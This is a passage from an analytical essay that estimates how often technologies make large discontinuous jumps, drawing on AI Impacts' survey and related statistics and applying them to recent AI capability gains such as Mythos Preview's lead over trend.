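Some of these jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't break the Atlantic speed record until one had the range to cross. When one did in 1919, all those gains in speed entered the record at once, much as the new sequencing machines entered NHGRI's cost curve in 2008. Grace (2020), who led the AI Impacts project, notes that anyone following the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

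### Can ordinary noise produce a ten-year jump?

If large jumps were tail draws, we could calculate their frequency from the volatility of ordinary years. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation between volatility and drift, K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76|μ|, gives a rough test. In a yearly record, a ten-year jump means eleven years of progress in one year, so the shock is 10|μ|. Measured in units of K, it is

10|μ| / (0.02 + 0.76|μ|)

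| Yearly improvement in logs | K from the fitted relation | Ten-year jump | Hundred-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 5.7 K | 57 K |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 8.6 K | 86 K |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 10 K | 104 K |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 12.5 K | 125 K |

For a technology that improves by about 8% a year or more, a ten-year jump is therefore a shock of at least ten K. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the logarithms of both quantities, which gives the same answer at a drift of 0.10.

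Individual technologies can fall far from the fitted line. For solar modules, with a K of 0.15, a ten-year jump is 6.7 K. For primary aluminium, using Farmer and Lafond's rounded estimates of 0.02 for the yearly improvement and 0.08 for K, it is only 2.5 K, which bell-curve noise would produce about once in 160 years. Ten-year jumps in slow, noisy series can therefore be extreme draws, and AI Impacts' robustness judgement is meant to exclude such cases.

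For the rest, the calculated chance depends almost entirely on the assumed tails of the noise. If the shocks follow a bell curve and K is known exactly, the chance of a ten-K year is about 1 in 10²³. If K is instead estimated from 33 past changes, the chance is about 1 in 60 billion. If the shocks follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 1 in 4,800. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but an event that happens once in 4,800 years could easily be missing from their 949 yearly changes.

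A hundred-year jump is too large even for heavy-tailed noise. At a drift of 0.10, the same t distribution would produce one about every five million years, but AI Impacts found them about once per thousand years of a trend's history. Other processes must cause them, and a curve fitted to ordinary years contains almost no information about how often those processes occur. The only practical way to estimate their frequency is to count the jumps and divide by the years of observation.

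### How low is the base rate?

AI Impacts gives several versions of the rate for large robust jumps:

- About 32% of the trends had at least one.
- The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one per thousand years.
- They made up 1.4% of new data points.
- They accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

The yearly rate is an average of the trends' individual rates. Pooling the years of all the trends instead gives about 0.02% a year, even with smaller jumps included, because a few records begin with thousands of years of poor data. Chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, because it is based on ten events.

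For AI, it matters a great deal whether the base rate is per data point or per year. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, or about seven a year. At that pace, a 1.4% chance per data point implies a large jump in roughly one year in ten, a hundred times the yearly rate. But most of AI Impacts' records advance at long intervals, so each new point has had far more time to move. The yearly rate seems the better guide, although it could be too low for a field that fits several decades of ordinary research into one decade.

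The base rate also depends on the type of measure. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size or building height, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its job had only two jumps, neither large. A broad AI capability index resembles the second group more than the first. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no ten-year jumps, though the image data covered only two years before the suspected jump.

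AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, when it had verified only about five jumps of ten years or more. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) After the larger survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

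The *Likelihood* page also considers arguments that AI is an exception. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which researchers could discover all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have remained rare. Another argument is based on the great gap in achievement between humans and other apes, despite their similar brains. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast progress comes when someone is aiming for it. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments convincing but treats the question as open.

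### Did the survey look only where jumps were likely?

The most obvious objection is that AI Impacts chose trends because somebody suspected a jump. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warns that any lesson drawn from this collection is biased in the same way. AI Impacts agrees that its figures are only a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. But it studied some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps at other times, which would partly offset the bias.

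In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for them. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had a big one. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, the rate is 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. The big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. From this he estimated that the chance of a jump is about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all, and about 0.1% a year for one chosen at random.

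This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Sempere guessed the one-third share and his classification relies on his own reading of each history. The 88-year wait also leaves out every technology whose wait has not ended.

According to a commenter who worked from AI Impacts' side, people suggested candidates, and the researchers kept those that seemed worth studying and only then gathered data and measured jumps. The 32% is the share of well-researched candidates that had a large robust jump, whereas Sempere estimated how many technologies would become strong candidates. The commenter added that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it will probably include a jump somewhere even if most of its parts improve smoothly. AI is also a broad category, so a forecaster should use a higher rate for a jump somewhere in AI than for a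 jump in overall capability.

Another commenter thought the distinction nearly useless, because almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. The commenter thought it better to ask whether the change was too sudden for other groups to respond. The growth of European ships could look smooth on a chart and still be a shock to the Aztecs. This is a fair criticism of using base rates to predict consequences, but it does not affect forecasts of a specific measure.

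### Jumps that money caused

Several of the jumps followed a surge of spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A commenter on Sempere's post argued that forecasters should treat such cases separately, because they can watch budgets directly and because AI budgets had little room for a surge of that size.

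The commenter calculated that a secret five-year American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million that AI projects cost at the time. At the growth rate of training compute that Amodei and Hernandez had estimated in 2018, that increase would equal slightly less than four years of progress, too little for even a moderate jump. In later data, compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, so the same increase would equal about six years of progress. Spending has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so measured in spending the increase would equal ten and a half years, just enough for a moderate jump.

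The reply was that AI Impacts' own list includes jumps caused by investment, so excluding them also means using a lower base rate. Both sides have a point. A forecaster who already has evidence about future budgets should use the rate for jumps without a spending surge and account for the chance of a surge separately. A forecaster without such evidence should count all the jumps.

### Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

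Some jumps in AI Impacts' data were followed by faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a jump in 1956 and by 129 afterward.

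Grace concluded that a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Jumps accompanied 14 out of 15 changes of rate, but that figure doesn't measure how often a jump comes with a change of rate. Twenty trends had jumps, and at most 14 of them had a matching change of rate. Of the 88 individual jumps, as few as 14, or 16%, could have come with one.

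Part of the association is also built into the method. Suppose the rate of progress becomes r times as fast, with no jump, and the next data point comes g years later. By AI Impacts' rule, that point is a jump of

g × (r − 1) years

If the rate of progress triples and the next measurement comes five years later, that measurement will show 15 years of progress at the old rate, which looks like a ten-year jump. Some of the survey's jumps may therefore be drift breaks, or lasting changes in the rate of progress, that look sudden because the data are sparse.

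The choice of trend can remove jumps as well as create them. Two measures of British warship size contain 17 jumps between 1637 and 1876 if a researcher treats the growth as exponential, but none if the researcher fits a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. Land speed records have no ten-year jumps when measured against one straight trend, but four when measured against several successive trends. AI Impacts normally switches to a faster trend after two jumps in a row and measures later jumps against the new rate. The base rate of jumps therefore already depends on many decisions about whether the drift had changed.

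### The 2026 jump in years of progress

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old AECI trend, which equals about five months of progress. AI Impacts' smallest category of discontinuity starts at ten years of progress, more than twenty times as much.

Other estimates are similar. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads Anthropic's graph as a gain of about 8 points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about six months. Subtracting the two months that passed, as AI Impacts does, leaves a jump of four months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

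AI Impacts had said it would expect more jumps in AI if recent progress included at least one jump of ten years or more on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. General capability is such a measure, but a five-month jump is far short of ten years.

We should not conclude that the event was negligible. At the public index's recent rate of 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points. By the relation described earlier, that would make METR's time horizon about two billion times as long. Few people who worry about sudden AI progress have anything so extreme in mind. In a fast-moving field, a one-year jump could matter more than a fifty-year jump in bridge building, and AI Impacts' survey does not show how often one-year jumps occur.

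### What each reading does to the yearly chance

The chance of a sudden advance next year is a weighted sum over the possible regimes:

P = w(N)p(N) + w(D)p(D) + w(V)p(V)

Each w is the probability that a reading is right, and each p is the yearly chance of a sudden advance if it is. N means no lasting change (either a tail draw or a one-off jump), D means a drift break, and V means a volatility break.

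In the solar example, the log price had been falling by 0.10 a year with a K of 0.15, and then fell by 0.55. Updating on that jump gave probabilities of 61% for no lasting change, 16% for a drift break to 0.25 a year, and 23% for a tripling of volatility to 0.45. The table uses these probabilities as the weights in the sum, for two definitions of a sudden advance. The first is a fall of 0.50, or five years of progress at the old rate. The second is a fall of 1.10, or eleven years of progress, which AI Impacts would count as a ten-year jump.

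Every row also needs an allowance for causes outside the usual noise. AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year covers robust jumps worth a century or more of progress. It found 14 of those among 20 robust jumps of ten years or more, so scaling the rate by 20/14 gives about 0.14% a year for jumps of ten years or more. This is probably too low for the smaller fall, but AI Impacts did not count jumps of that size.

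| Reading | Weight | Chance of a fall of at least 0.50 | Chance of a fall of at least 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting change | 61% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Drift break | 16% | 4.9% | 0.14% |
| Volatility break | 23% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Weighted sum after the jump | | 5.4% | 0.44% |
| Weighted sum before the jump | | 1.0% | 0.17% |

The last row uses the earlier weights of 96%, 2% and 2%. Seeing the jump makes another very good year about five times as likely and a ten-year jump between two and three times as likely. Most of both increases comes from the volatility break, even though that reading is far from the most probable.

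If the forecaster were certain that the jump was a tail draw, little would change. Putting the jump back into the data slightly increases the estimates of K and the drift, so the chance of the smaller fall rises from 0.5% to about 1.2%, while the chance of the larger fall stays at 0.14%. A one-off jump with a known outside cause belongs in the count of such events instead. In a survey like AI Impacts', adding an eleventh event to the existing ten would raise the rate by a tenth.

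A drift break mainly has its effect in years without a jump. Each of those years adds an extra 0.15 of progress, so within seven years the technology gains as much as it would from a ten-year jump. Later jumps also represent fewer years of progress, because the yearly rate is higher. A fall of 1.10 is eleven years of progress at the old rate but only 4.4 at the new one, and after subtracting the year that passed, AI Impacts would no longer count it. A forecaster who watches only for jumps could therefore report that AI had become less prone to sudden progress and miss that its overall progress had sped up.

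The AECI shows the same effect. At METR's estimate of the new rate, the extra progress each year is more than twice the size of Mythos Preview's jump. Another 5.8-point jump would equal less than two and a half months of progress, instead of five at the old rate. An AI research process that keeps accelerating need not produce any jumps. AI Impacts argues that in an intelligence explosion, where AI improves AI, each step would be only slightly faster than the last, though the result could feel like a jump to people outside the process.

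A volatility break raises the chance of another leap the most, but it also makes large shortfalls more likely. If the models' typical scatter around the trend tripled from 1.2 points, the figure for the public index, to 3.6, about one model in nineteen would land at least 5.8 points above the line, and as many would land that far below it. The record-setting models on the public index have stayed much closer to their trend than this, so the volatility reading should get less weight for AI capability than for the solar example.

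The weights should change as new data arrive. In the solar example, an average year after the jump lowers the probability of a volatility break to 10% and the chance of a ten-year jump to 0.27%. If the year is instead two K worse than average, they rise to 42% and 0.69%, so a bad year can be a reason to think sudden progress more likely.

### Counting one event twice

The weighted sum can validly divide a single jump among several explanations because the weights add up to 100%. The error is to give the jump its full effect under more than one explanation.

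The easiest way to count the fast years twice is to accept a drift break and then estimate volatility around the old average. In the made-up fast record from earlier, the average change is 0.20 for nine years and 0.45 for the next six. The volatility is 0.18 when measured around one average for all fifteen years, but 0.13 when measured around the two separate averages. A forecaster who adopts the new drift of 0.45 but keeps the volatility of 0.18 uses the fast years to raise both the drift and K. That makes a year of 0.90, double the new rate, look about twenty times as likely as it should.

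The forecaster can also double-count the jump by adding it to the count of outside causes while leaving it in the data used to estimate K. Its effect then enters both the 0.14% and the noise. To avoid this, the forecaster should choose, within each reading, one parameter for the jump to inform and exclude it when estimating the others.

One event can also appear in several series. The Pyramid of Djoser set records in three of AI Impacts' height trends, and the flight of 1919 set records in the trends for both passengers and weapons. Such overlaps are why ten events produced 14 large robust jumps. Mythos Preview was ahead of trend on both the AECI and Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but these are two measurements of one model and should count as one event.
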